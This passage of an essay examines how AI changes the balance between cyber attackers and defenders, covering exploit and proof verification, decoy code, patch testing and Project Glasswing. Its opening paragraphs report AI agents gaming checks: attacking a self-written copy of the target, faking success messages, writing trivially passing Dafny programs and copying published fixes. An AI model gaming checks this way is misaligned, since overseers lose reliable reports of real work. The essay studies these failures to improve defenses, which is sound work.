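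Some agents wrote their own copy of the vulnerable code and attacked that. One exploit printed a success message even when its own test had failed. The team wasn't training models, and some errors came from misleading instructions, but training software that rewarded models for meeting these conditions would have reinforced all 116 results. Better checks help a great deal. *SmartPoC* (2025) describes a tool for blockchain programs that rejects exploits that alter their target, then judges the rest by what happens when they run. Experts reviewed the exploits it confirmed and found that about 98 percent were genuine.

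On the proof side, Tan trained a small open model to write verified programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in prover. The average reward on tasks the model had not practiced rose from 0.022 to 0.581 out of 1. But when Tan read some of the answers, one program always returned 0, which passed because the specification required only that the result be zero or more. Another program called a function in its specification that already computed the answer. The prover was right to accept both programs, since they met their specifications.

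The share of programs that passed rose from 9.7 to 31.1 percent after Tan removed tasks with weak or revealing specifications and let the model correct its errors. The filter removed most of the original tasks from one source. Nobody knows how much of the rise was genuine, because Tan examined only five tasks to find out.

Software repair, another defensive task, has similar problems. *MiMo-V2.6* describes models that were supposed to fix a bug but instead downloaded a newer version of the software and copied the published fix.

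*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tests which checking errors do the most damage in training. The researchers took an exact score for a model's decisions and the reasons behind them, and corrupted it in seven ways. Models learned to game the checkers that accepted too much. This kind of error teaches a model to produce bad attempts, whereas being too strict just wastes some good ones.

Developers can make rewards for both exploits and proofs hard to game when the same rule applies to every program. An agent can't easily fake the theft of a fresh random secret, and it can't weaken a theorem that software generates from the finished executable. Both kinds of reward are harder to protect when the rule is specific to one program, because somebody has to write down what counts as success.

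### Training attackers and defenders against each other

Saghir considers a way to supply the missing score for intrusion detection. Developers could let an attacking model and a defending model practice against each other in a simulated network. Since the training software knows exactly when the attacker broke in, it can mark every "all clear" as right or wrong. The two models also supply each other with endless practice, much as game-playing programs improve by playing against themselves. Saghir thinks this would work well up to a point, but has five reservations:

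1. The defender learns to recognize only the attacks that its opponent can produce.
2. A simulated network leaves out features of real ones, and real attackers can exploit whatever is missing.
3. To know that the defense is complete, one would have to know that the simulated attacker is, which is just as hard to establish.
4. Real networks keep changing, unlike the rules of chess, so the training goes out of date.
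5. Somebody has to decide how to score false alarms and late detections, and these choices may not suit a real organization.

The attacker's limited range of techniques is the most serious of these problems, and the worry about completeness is largely the same problem. Saghir points out that SolarWinds and Log4Shell, two of the most damaging security incidents of recent years, involved techniques that no red team was practicing. Unrealistic or outdated simulations are also a problem for attacking models, but an attacker soon finds out whether an exploit works on the real target.

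Saghir concludes that this kind of training can make a defense measurably better but never provably complete. That is probably right, but it undermines the third premise. The training argument is about how fast models improve, and a defending model can quickly get better at recognizing known attacks without any guarantee about unknown ones. Proofs do provide that guarantee for the bad states they cover.

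### False leads that are costly to rule out

Checking a finished exploit is easy, but turning a suspicion into an exploit takes an AI agent a lot of work. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this work verification in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, but in the formula above it is part of g, the cost of an attempt, not c. They analyzed 300 runs in which the model Qwen3.8-Flash searched open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Investigating a suspicion cost 11.1 times as much as forming one. On average, the agent formed 32 suspicions per run and started investigating 24 of them. It abandoned 63 percent of the investigations it started.

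The team's system, RedHerring, takes advantage of this by adding false leads to a program. Each one is a piece of code that looks like a known type of vulnerability but is harmless because it sits behind a condition that no input can meet, so it never runs. A suspicious agent will find it very hard to work out that the condition is impossible, but the defender can prove it immediately with secret information.

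One version of the condition is met by any whole number whose square leaves a certain remainder when divided by N. Suppose N is 15 and the remainder is 2. Anyone who knows that 15 = 3 × 5 can show that no such number exists, because its square would also leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and squares divided by 3 leave only 0 or 1. In RedHerring, N is the product of two large secret primes, and there is no publicly known fast way to settle the question without them. The defender, who knows the primes, therefore has a short proof that no number meets the condition, while the attacker has neither that proof nor a counterexample.

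Zhang and colleagues added five false leads to each of 70 test cases from 33 projects. They gave five AI models up to three hours and 300 rounds per case, with and without the false leads. With the false leads present, the models confirmed 38.7 to 60.4 percent fewer real vulnerabilities and used 30.6 to 51.5 percent of their output investigating those leads. The models that used the largest share of their output on false leads also had the largest drops in confirmed vulnerabilities.

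Even when the team warned Qwen3.8-Flash that both versions of the code might contain decoys, it found 37.2 percent fewer vulnerabilities in the version with decoys than in the original. The warning also reduced the number found in the original, perhaps because the model misclassified real bugs as decoys. The added code slowed the programs by less than 1 percent but made their source code 13.8 percent longer.

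RedHerring doesn't remove any vulnerabilities, so a determined attacker can compensate by searching longer. If findings grow in proportion to the budget, a 60.4 percent reduction means the attacker needs about 2.5 times the budget to find as many as before. The false leads would also waste the time of volunteers who search open-source code for bugs to report. Anyone trying to prove the program safe would need the secret primes. The method is therefore better suited to owners who check their own code than to projects that rely on outsiders.

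### How fast AI is improving at exploits and at proofs

The best measurements of offensive capability use time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that leading models complete 80 percent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly a sixfold increase per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then significantly exceeded this trend. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar estimate by the firm Lyptus Research, a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024.

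Nobody seems to have published a comparable time horizon for proofs about software, but test scores have risen very quickly. When the VeriContest benchmark appeared in May 2026, the best model proved 13.95 percent of the programs correct at the first attempt. In October, Serbanuta and colleagues reported proofs for all of them. The results aren't directly comparable, because the October agents used Lean instead of the original prover and could submit each proof up to 40 times. The team therefore also tested Opus 5.5 under the benchmark's own rules on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs, and the model failed on only one. Better models probably account for most of the improvement.

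Smaller models have also improved. In a test on ten of the theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all 43 attempts, while the later Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at every setting except the lowest.

The parallel system that Ganguly and colleagues tested on Olympiad problems is also strong at proofs about software. It proved or refuted 597 of 600 statements in one established set of software-verification problems and all 189 in another. It also attempted 2,000 of the harder statements from AEGIS and proved 52.7 percent of them within half an hour each. Even a perfect prover might score below 100 percent on this measure, because AEGIS deliberately generates some false statements.

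| Task | Result in May 2026 | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits (ExploitGym) | 17.5% | 33.7%, with longer runs |
| Proving short programs correct (VeriContest) | 13.95%, with one attempt | 100%, with up to 40 submissions |

The later exploit figure is OpenAI's own result for GPT-5.6 Sol, as reported by the security vendor Penligent. The table can't show which skill is improving faster, because ExploitGym uses large real programs and VeriContest uses short solutions to competition problems. But it counts against the prediction that defense will stagnate for lack of a score. Proving programs correct is a defensive task that a machine can score, and models went from proving about one in seven of the VeriContest solutions correct to proving all of them within five months.

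## What defenders gain from running exploits themselves

Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers to search their own software for exploits first. An exploit shows them what to patch, helps them decide which bug reports to believe, and lets them test whether a patch works.

### Telling real reports from invented ones

Anyone with an AI model can now produce a plausible vulnerability report in seconds. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how this burdens open-source projects. Prompting a model to find a "problem" takes little effort, but a maintainer may need hours to establish that the problem doesn't exist. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports so they would receive fewer bad ones, according to *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings,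 and the verification bottleneck*, an essay by the security consultancy SRLabs.

If every report must include an exploit, a machine can do most of the sorting. *Vulnerability Finding and PoCs*, a post from the Austrian university JKU, points out that the exploit in a false report won't work. SRLabs recommends a slightly looser rule. Before anyone spends time on a report, it should contain a minimal input that reproduces the problem, a failing test, or an argument that an outsider's input can reach a sensitive operation.

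Suppose a project receives 1,000 reports, of which 100 are real, and a maintainer needs two hours to assess each one. Assessing them all takes 2,000 hours. If 60 of the real reports include a working exploit and the maintainers assess only those, they need 120 hours but miss 40 real vulnerabilities.

The number of real vulnerabilities defenders miss depends on how much evidence they require. Claude Opus 4.6 could rarely turn the real vulnerabilities it found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits, so a project that required full exploits would have rejected nearly all of Claude's reports. An input that triggers a memory-error detector is much easier to produce, and requiring one still rules out reports of memory errors that don't exist.

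An exploit is better evidence that a bug is real than that it is serious. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 partners early access to Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update, reports that human experts had assessed 1,752 vulnerabilities that the model rated high or critical. They found that 90.6 percent were real but agreed with the rating for only 62.4 percent.

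Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public record of its findings in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for a security company about five months into the project. Among findings whose severity both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3 percent those ratings. Garrity also questioned Anthropic's figures for how many findings were real, because the record listed 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones. The curl maintainers received five findings from Mythos, of which three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability.

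### A patch that stops one exploit

Once maintainers have accepted a report, they can use its exploit to test the patch. If P is the old program, P′ the patched one and e the exploit, they want to see that

Bad(P, e) ∧ ¬Bad(P′, e)

The owner can test a patch by running the exploit on the original program and again on the patched program, P′. But they want to know that no input triggers bad behavior in P′ (∀x ¬Bad(P′, x)), or at least that no input can still use this particular vulnerability. The second run confirms this for only one input.

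A good test has to catch both repairs that leave the program exploitable and repairs that break it. Suppose a programmer repairs the faulty length check by rejecting only messages with n = 65,532. The reported exploit stops working, but a message with n = 65,533 still overflows the buffer. Another programmer might reject every message, which stops all the exploits but makes the program useless.

Real patches fail in subtler ways. The Java library plexus-utils unpacks archives into a chosen folder. An attacker could put a file named "../escape.txt" in an archive, and the library would write it outside that folder. In 2016 the maintainers added a check that the file's full path begins with the folder's path. If the folder is /tmp/x/target, the check rejects /tmp/x/escape.txt but accepts /tmp/x/target_EVIL/f, which is in a different folder whose path begins with the same characters. More than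 nine years later, the maintainers fixed this by requiring a slash after the folder's name.

The example comes from Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2Patch*, who built a system that looks for such gaps by setting two AI agents against each other:

1. The attacking agent writes an exploit for a known vulnerability, and ordinary software runs it to confirm that it works.
2. The patching agent changes the program until the exploit fails.
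3. The attacking agent looks for a different exploit that uses the same vulnerability in the patched program.
4. If it finds one, the patching agent has to stop that one too. The agents repeat this for up to four rounds.
5. The software reruns every exploit against the final patch and checks that the program still does its job.

An exploit can also fail because a patch broke the test setup, even though the vulnerability is still there. The system therefore has a third verdict, "inconclusive", which earns the patch no credit. The system also prevents the patching agent from deleting exploits and the attacking agent from weakening the program.

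In 41 of 101 runs, each on a different vulnerability, the attacking agent got past a patch that had stopped the original exploit. Some of the new exploits may be close variants of old ones, so fewer runs may have produced a really different attack. Later rounds were not much less productive, and about half of the 15 runs that reached a third round produced another exploit.

The team then tested the final patches with human-written exploits that the agents had never seen. Patches from a single attempt without any exploit stopped 78.1 percent of the attacks that the official fixes stop, and patches from the full process stopped 84.7 percent. The cost per vulnerability rose from $0.45 to $2.09. Patches from the full process also stopped 62.5 percent of the attacks that get past the official fixes, compared with 42.1 percent for the single-attempt patches. Maintainers have since closed 14 of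 these gaps in official fixes, one nine and a half years after the original fix.

All these runs used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The stronger GLM 5.2 raised the 84.7 percent to 92.1 percent, which still leaves some attacks open. When the attacking agent stops, the defender knows only that this agent found nothing more within its budget.

A patch can also stop an attack but break something else. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a request to count down from 9.9 crashed the programming language PHP. The developers' patch returns the correct ten numbers, while an AI system's patch returns an error message. Both patches stop the crash and pass all the earlier tests, but the AI patch fails a new test the developers wrote, which requires the ten numbers. Across 209 vulnerabilities, more than 40 percent of the AI patches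 that stopped the exploit and passed the old tests failed the developers' new ones.

In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 11 AI agents 213 vulnerabilities to repair. To test for both kinds of failure, they attacked each patched program with variants of the original exploit and compared its output on harmless inputs with that of a carefully checked reference version. The three best agents stopped the original exploit more than 97 percent of the time, but only 57 to 59 percent of their patches also passed the other tests.

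Agents often go wrong by adding a check where the program crashes instead of fixing the mistake that caused the crash. In mruby, an implementation of the language Ruby, the compiler sometimes passed data in the wrong form, and another component crashed when it read the data. An agent added a check to that component, which stopped the reported crash, but similar requests could still crash the program, and others silently produced wrong answers. Shen and colleagues chose vulnerabilities whose cause lies away from the crash, so agents may do better on ordinary ones.

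An expert who works out the cause can usually judge such a patch reliably, according to *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), but there are too many vulnerabilities for experts to do this every time. A proof about the patched program covers every variant of the exploit. In the October experiment with fuzzing harnesses, an agent that patched a library had to prove that the new version never crashed, which no number of blocked exploits could have established. A patch that returned an error message instead of ten numbers would still meet this requirement, unless the specification also required the numbers.

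### How many vulnerabilities a defender has to fix

Suppose a program has many vulnerabilities, all equally easy to find, and its defenders have fixed 90 percent of them. An attacker has found 10 of the original vulnerabilities at random. Each has a 10 percent chance of still being open, so the chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If the defenders had fixed 99 percent, that chance would be about 10 percent.

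| Share fixed | Attacker has found 1 | Attacker has found 10 | Attacker has found 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

When attackers find ten times as many vulnerabilities, defenders have to leave about a tenth as many open to keep the risk roughly the same. This quantifies Schell's complaint, but it also shows that partial success is useful. Closing 99 percent of vulnerabilities instead of 90 percent leaves only a tenth as many open, so the improvement is much larger than it looks.

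An attacker who searches the patched program finds only unfixed vulnerabilities, but finds them more slowly. With 90 percent fixed, a search long enough to find 10 in the original program now finds one on average. The chance of finding at least one is then about 63 percent, almost the same as before.

Incomplete patches weaken these results. *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) cites an estimate that 7 percent of security patches don't fully fix their vulnerability and another 5 percent introduce a new one. If the defenders have patched 99 percent of the vulnerabilities, but 7 percent of the patches leave a gap that the attacker also finds, only about 92 percent of the vulnerabilities are closed. The attacker who finds 10 vulnerabilities then has a 56 percent chance of getting in, compared with 10 percent if every patch worked.

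If its premises hold on the real machine, a proof removes a whole class of vulnerabilities, including those nobody has found. In the model, the share fixed for that class becomes 100 percent, so the risk from it is zero however many the attacker would have found. The proof doesn't affect other classes. If 7 of the attacker's 10 finds in the original program are memory errors and a proof rules out all memory errors, the other three still give the attacker a 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent, chance of getting in.

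### When two searchers find the same vulnerability

Defenders don't need to fix a large share of all vulnerabilities if they fix the ones that attackers find. In a pessimistic example from Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), a product has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to appear on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours a year finds about 10,000, which is 1 percent of the total. The defender therefore has only about a 1 percent chance of having found the attacker's bug, despite doing 10,000 times as much testing.

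The result depends on two assumptions, that there are very many bugs and that each side finds them at random. Two studies from 2017 measured how often different people find the same vulnerability. Ablon and Bogart, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied a private collection of exploits for vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers. They estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 percent of the vulnerabilities in such a collection within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris, in *Taking Stock*, used public records for browsers and other software to estimate that 15 to 20 percent of vulnerabilities are found again by someone else within a year.

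At either rate, defenders could not have relied on finding the same vulnerabilities as attackers. If an attacker had found 10, defenders would have needed about a 93 percent chance of finding and fixing each one to have an even chance of fixing them all.

AI might raise these rates, since many people now search the same code with the same few models, but there is little evidence so far. Garrity counted 18 Glasswing findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and expects more as unreported findings get older. But maintainers may have fixed some of them by accident while changing other code.

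Davi Ottenheimer, a critic of Anthropic, spent 75 cents running two of the company's cheaper models for two minutes. They found eight vulnerabilities, two of which Mythos had also found, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). If the eight were a random sample, this would suggest Mythos had found about a quarter of the vulnerabilities in that code, but with so few cases the true share could be from about 3 to 65 percent. Other examples are mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography in late 2026, but Mythos missed the timing bug that Chung found in a part of Linux where Mythos had found another.

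If attackers tend to find the same vulnerabilities as defenders, each fix is more likely to prevent an attack, but attackers are also more likely to exploit the vulnerabilities that defenders have found and not yet patched.

### Whether vulnerabilities run out

Searching would be nearly hopeless for a defender if software had Anderson's million bugs, so the actual number matters. Mozilla fixed 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox 148 after a scan with Claude Opus 4.6, and 271 in Firefox 150 after a scan with an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes optimistically that the number of bugs is limited and that defenders can now hope to find them all.

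Mozilla's main argument is that people designed Firefox in separate parts so they could reason about each one. Its team has seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and no kind of bug that Mythos can't find. According to TechSpot, Mozilla's Bobby Holley told Wired that automated search now covers the full range of such bugs, "as far as we can tell".

*Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) gives a proof of sorts for the opposite view, using a 622-line C program called the Vulnerability Factory. The program starts with 11 vulnerabilities, and each run writes and compiles a new module that contains five more. After k runs there are 11 + 5k, so the total has no limit. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos argue that every vulnerability would qualify for its own CVE identifier, because each module is a separate piece of software that somebody could fix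 on its own.

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't contradict Mozilla. The program can have endless vulnerabilities only because it never stops producing new code. Any one version of Firefox has a fixed amount of code, and so a finite number of places to repair. But that isn't enough to make Mozilla's plan work, since Anderson's million bugs are finite too.

The security researcher Dan Geer posed the practical question of whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. If they are sparse, each fix noticeably reduces the number left, but if they are dense, one more fix makes almost no difference. Earlier studies gave mixed answers. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos cite a study of the operating system OpenBSD, which found that the rate at which people reported vulnerabilities in the original code fell over seven and a half years. Another study, of two web servers, found a roughly constant rate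 of discovery, as one would expect if the supply of vulnerabilities were very large.

The jump from 22 to 271 in Mozilla's numbers shows that the first search was far from complete, and the second may have been too. If later, stronger models searched the same code and found little, that would be better evidence that few vulnerabilities remain.

New code also brings new vulnerabilities. Suppose a program's developers add 20 vulnerabilities a month, and each month reviewers find and fix a tenth of those open. The number of open vulnerabilities levels off at 200, when reviewers are fixing 20 a month. If better tools let reviewers fix half of them each month, the number levels off at 40. If a scan of every change also catches 9 out of 10 new vulnerabilities before release, it falls to 4. Mozilla plans to scan changes to Firefox as developers submit them, according to Help Net Security's *What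 Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*.

So vulnerabilities may never run out in software that people keep changing, but they can become rare. Mozilla cautions that if AI systems write code that people can no longer understand, bugs may become harder to find at least as fast as the tools improve.

### Spending more than the attacker

If every search finds something, the side that searches more should win. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Breunig (April 2026) argued that a defender must spend more on discovering exploits than attackers will spend on using them. The title refers to cryptocurrencies in which computers earn coins by doing large amounts of calculation, so whoever has the most computing power earns the most.

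Breunig's evidence is a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which AI models attempted a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network. The institute estimates that the takeover would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model succeeded. Each attempt cost about $12,500, or about $42,000 per success. Every model was still making progress when its budget ran out.

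Breunig expects developers to add a hardening phase after writing and reviewing their code, in which models search for exploits until the budget runs out. How much developers need to spend depends on how much an exploit is worth to an attacker. Widely used open-source libraries have an advantage because many companies can share the cost of searching them, although a flaw in such a library is also worth more to attackers.

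The programmer antirez objects to comparing the search for bugs to mining coins. More computation always yields more coins eventually, but a model that can't understand a certain bug will never find it, however many times it runs. If a model has a 2 percent chance of finding a bug in each run, 200 runs will find it about 98 percent of the time. Repeated searches by one model therefore stop turning up new bugs eventually, and the side with the better model wins.

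The example antirez gives is an old bug in OpenBSD's network code. Finding it requires connecting a missing check, a number that overflows and code that the program should never reach in that state. When he tried weaker models, they sometimes flagged the missing check or the overflow, but they didn't connect the problems to each other.

Both accounts can hold at different budgets. The AI Security Institute found that recent models can make good use of far larger budgets than older ones, so the point at which searching stops turning up new vulnerabilities may be far away. Until then, whichever side has the larger budget finds more. A defender who reaches that point first leaves little for an attacker with the same model to find, though an attacker with a better model can start finding more. This is the argument for giving defenders early access to new models, as Project Glasswing does.

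Proofs are an exception to Breunig's rule. If a defender has proved that a program can't write outside a buffer, and the proof's premises hold, an attacker won't find such a write no matter how much they spend. The defender has to pay to create and maintain the proof, but doesn't have to match the attacker's budget.

### AI agents on both sides of a contest

Most studies measure attack and defense separately. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) had AI agents attack and defend at the same time in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a training site for hackers. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable computers. Each team had one agent to repair its own computer and another to break into the opponent's. Matches lasted 15 minutes, and teams lost points if their services stopped working. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.

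Each match had two teams, so there were 46 attempts at each task. The defenders look far better or somewhat worse than the attackers, depending on what counts as success.

| What the team achieved | Teams, of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: got into the opponent's computer | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defense: repaired at least one vulnerability | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defense: also kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
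| Defense: also kept the opponent out | 7 | 15.2% |

The difference between 54.3 and 28.3 percent is statistically significant, but the tasks are unequal because one repair may leave several ways in, and an attacker needs only one. More than half of the teams that repaired something failed to keep their services fully available, sometimes because an agent broke an unrelated part of the computer. Defenders did worse than attackers on the strictest measure, which is closest to what an owner wants, but that difference was not statistically significant in a sample of this size.

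Even the 15.2 percent slightly overstates the defenders' success, since it includes teams whose opponents failed to find a way in. The defending agents also had full control of their computers from the start, while the attackers knew only a network address. But the defenders had only 15 minutes to repair computers they had never seen, and both sides' models have improved greatly since 2025. The study is better evidence of how much the definition of success matters than of which side AI helps today.

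### Waiting for the patch

An exploit works as soon as it exists, but a patch or a program with a proof protects a computer only after somebody has written, tested and installed it. Project Glasswing shows how long the delay can be. The table gives the state of Anthropic's open-source scan in May 2026.

| Stage | High- or critical-severity vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 |
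| People have assessed | 1,752 |
| Of these, real | 1,587 |
| Maintainers have received | 530 |
| Maintainers have patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched about 14 percent of the 530 vulnerabilities they had received, some of which Anthropic passed on without a full assessment because the maintainers preferred that. Anthropic says that many reports were recent and that it had probably missed some patches. But it acknowledges that it is adding work to an overloaded system. A serious vulnerability takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

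Companies that repair their own code can move faster because they don't have to persuade a volunteer in another organization to accept each report. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, these companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

By Garrity's count a few months later, the total had grown to 26,153 findings of all severities. Anthropic's detailed record listed 202 of them as fixed and its dashboard listed 421, so at least 98 percent had no known fix. The security expert Bruce Schneier also found the lack of patches strange. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he wrote in June that there was "something fishy about the data" and criticized Anthropic for withholding the details. Outsiders can't check most of the findings, because publishing an exploit before the patch would help attackers, but the backlog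 doesn't show that the findings are false.

Writing the patch is only part of the delay. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, which an estimated 70 percent of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws leaked early, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

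SC Media UK reported that by October 26, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, though there was no sign of mass attacks. Five days is a short time to update most of the web. If half of the unpatched sites install the patch each week, about 61 percent are still vulnerable after five days. Hospitals take more than a year on average to install patches.

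AI had helped the defenders find both flaws first, but to keep their lead they then had to keep the flaws secret and get the patches installed quickly. A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, because anyone can compare the new code with the old. A component proved free of a class of flaws would also need installing, but that one installation could replace a long series of patches for those flaws.

Defenders can gain time with measures that don't depend on a particular patch. Anthropic recommends secure default settings, a second login step and thorough logs. Firefox runs each website in a separate compartment, so an attacker usually needs one bug to take over the compartment and another to escape it. Help Net Security quotes the security consultant Brian Honan, who was struck that such layered defenses repeatedly kept Mythos from exploiting vulnerabilities it had found.

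Schneier thinks the balance between attackers and defenders depends mainly on patching. After Mozilla announced its 271 fixes, he agreed in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) that the technology favors defenders, provided they can patch and get the patches to users quickly. Three weeks earlier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, he had explained that this condition is likely to hold for new software, where defenders have the advantage because developers can find and repair vulnerabilities before release.

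He was less confident about software already in use. Repairing a flaw often takes a broader understanding of the program than finding it, which fits the high failure rates of AI patches in the 2026 studies. Large organizations also test updates before installing them, because a faulty one could stop their work. If AI can speed up both the writing and the testing, he expects defenders to gain the advantage there too. If it can't, attackers will still have time to exploit flaws before updates are installed. The worst cases are devices such as internet-connected refrigerators, cars and factory controls. Many have no security team, and some can't accept updates at all.
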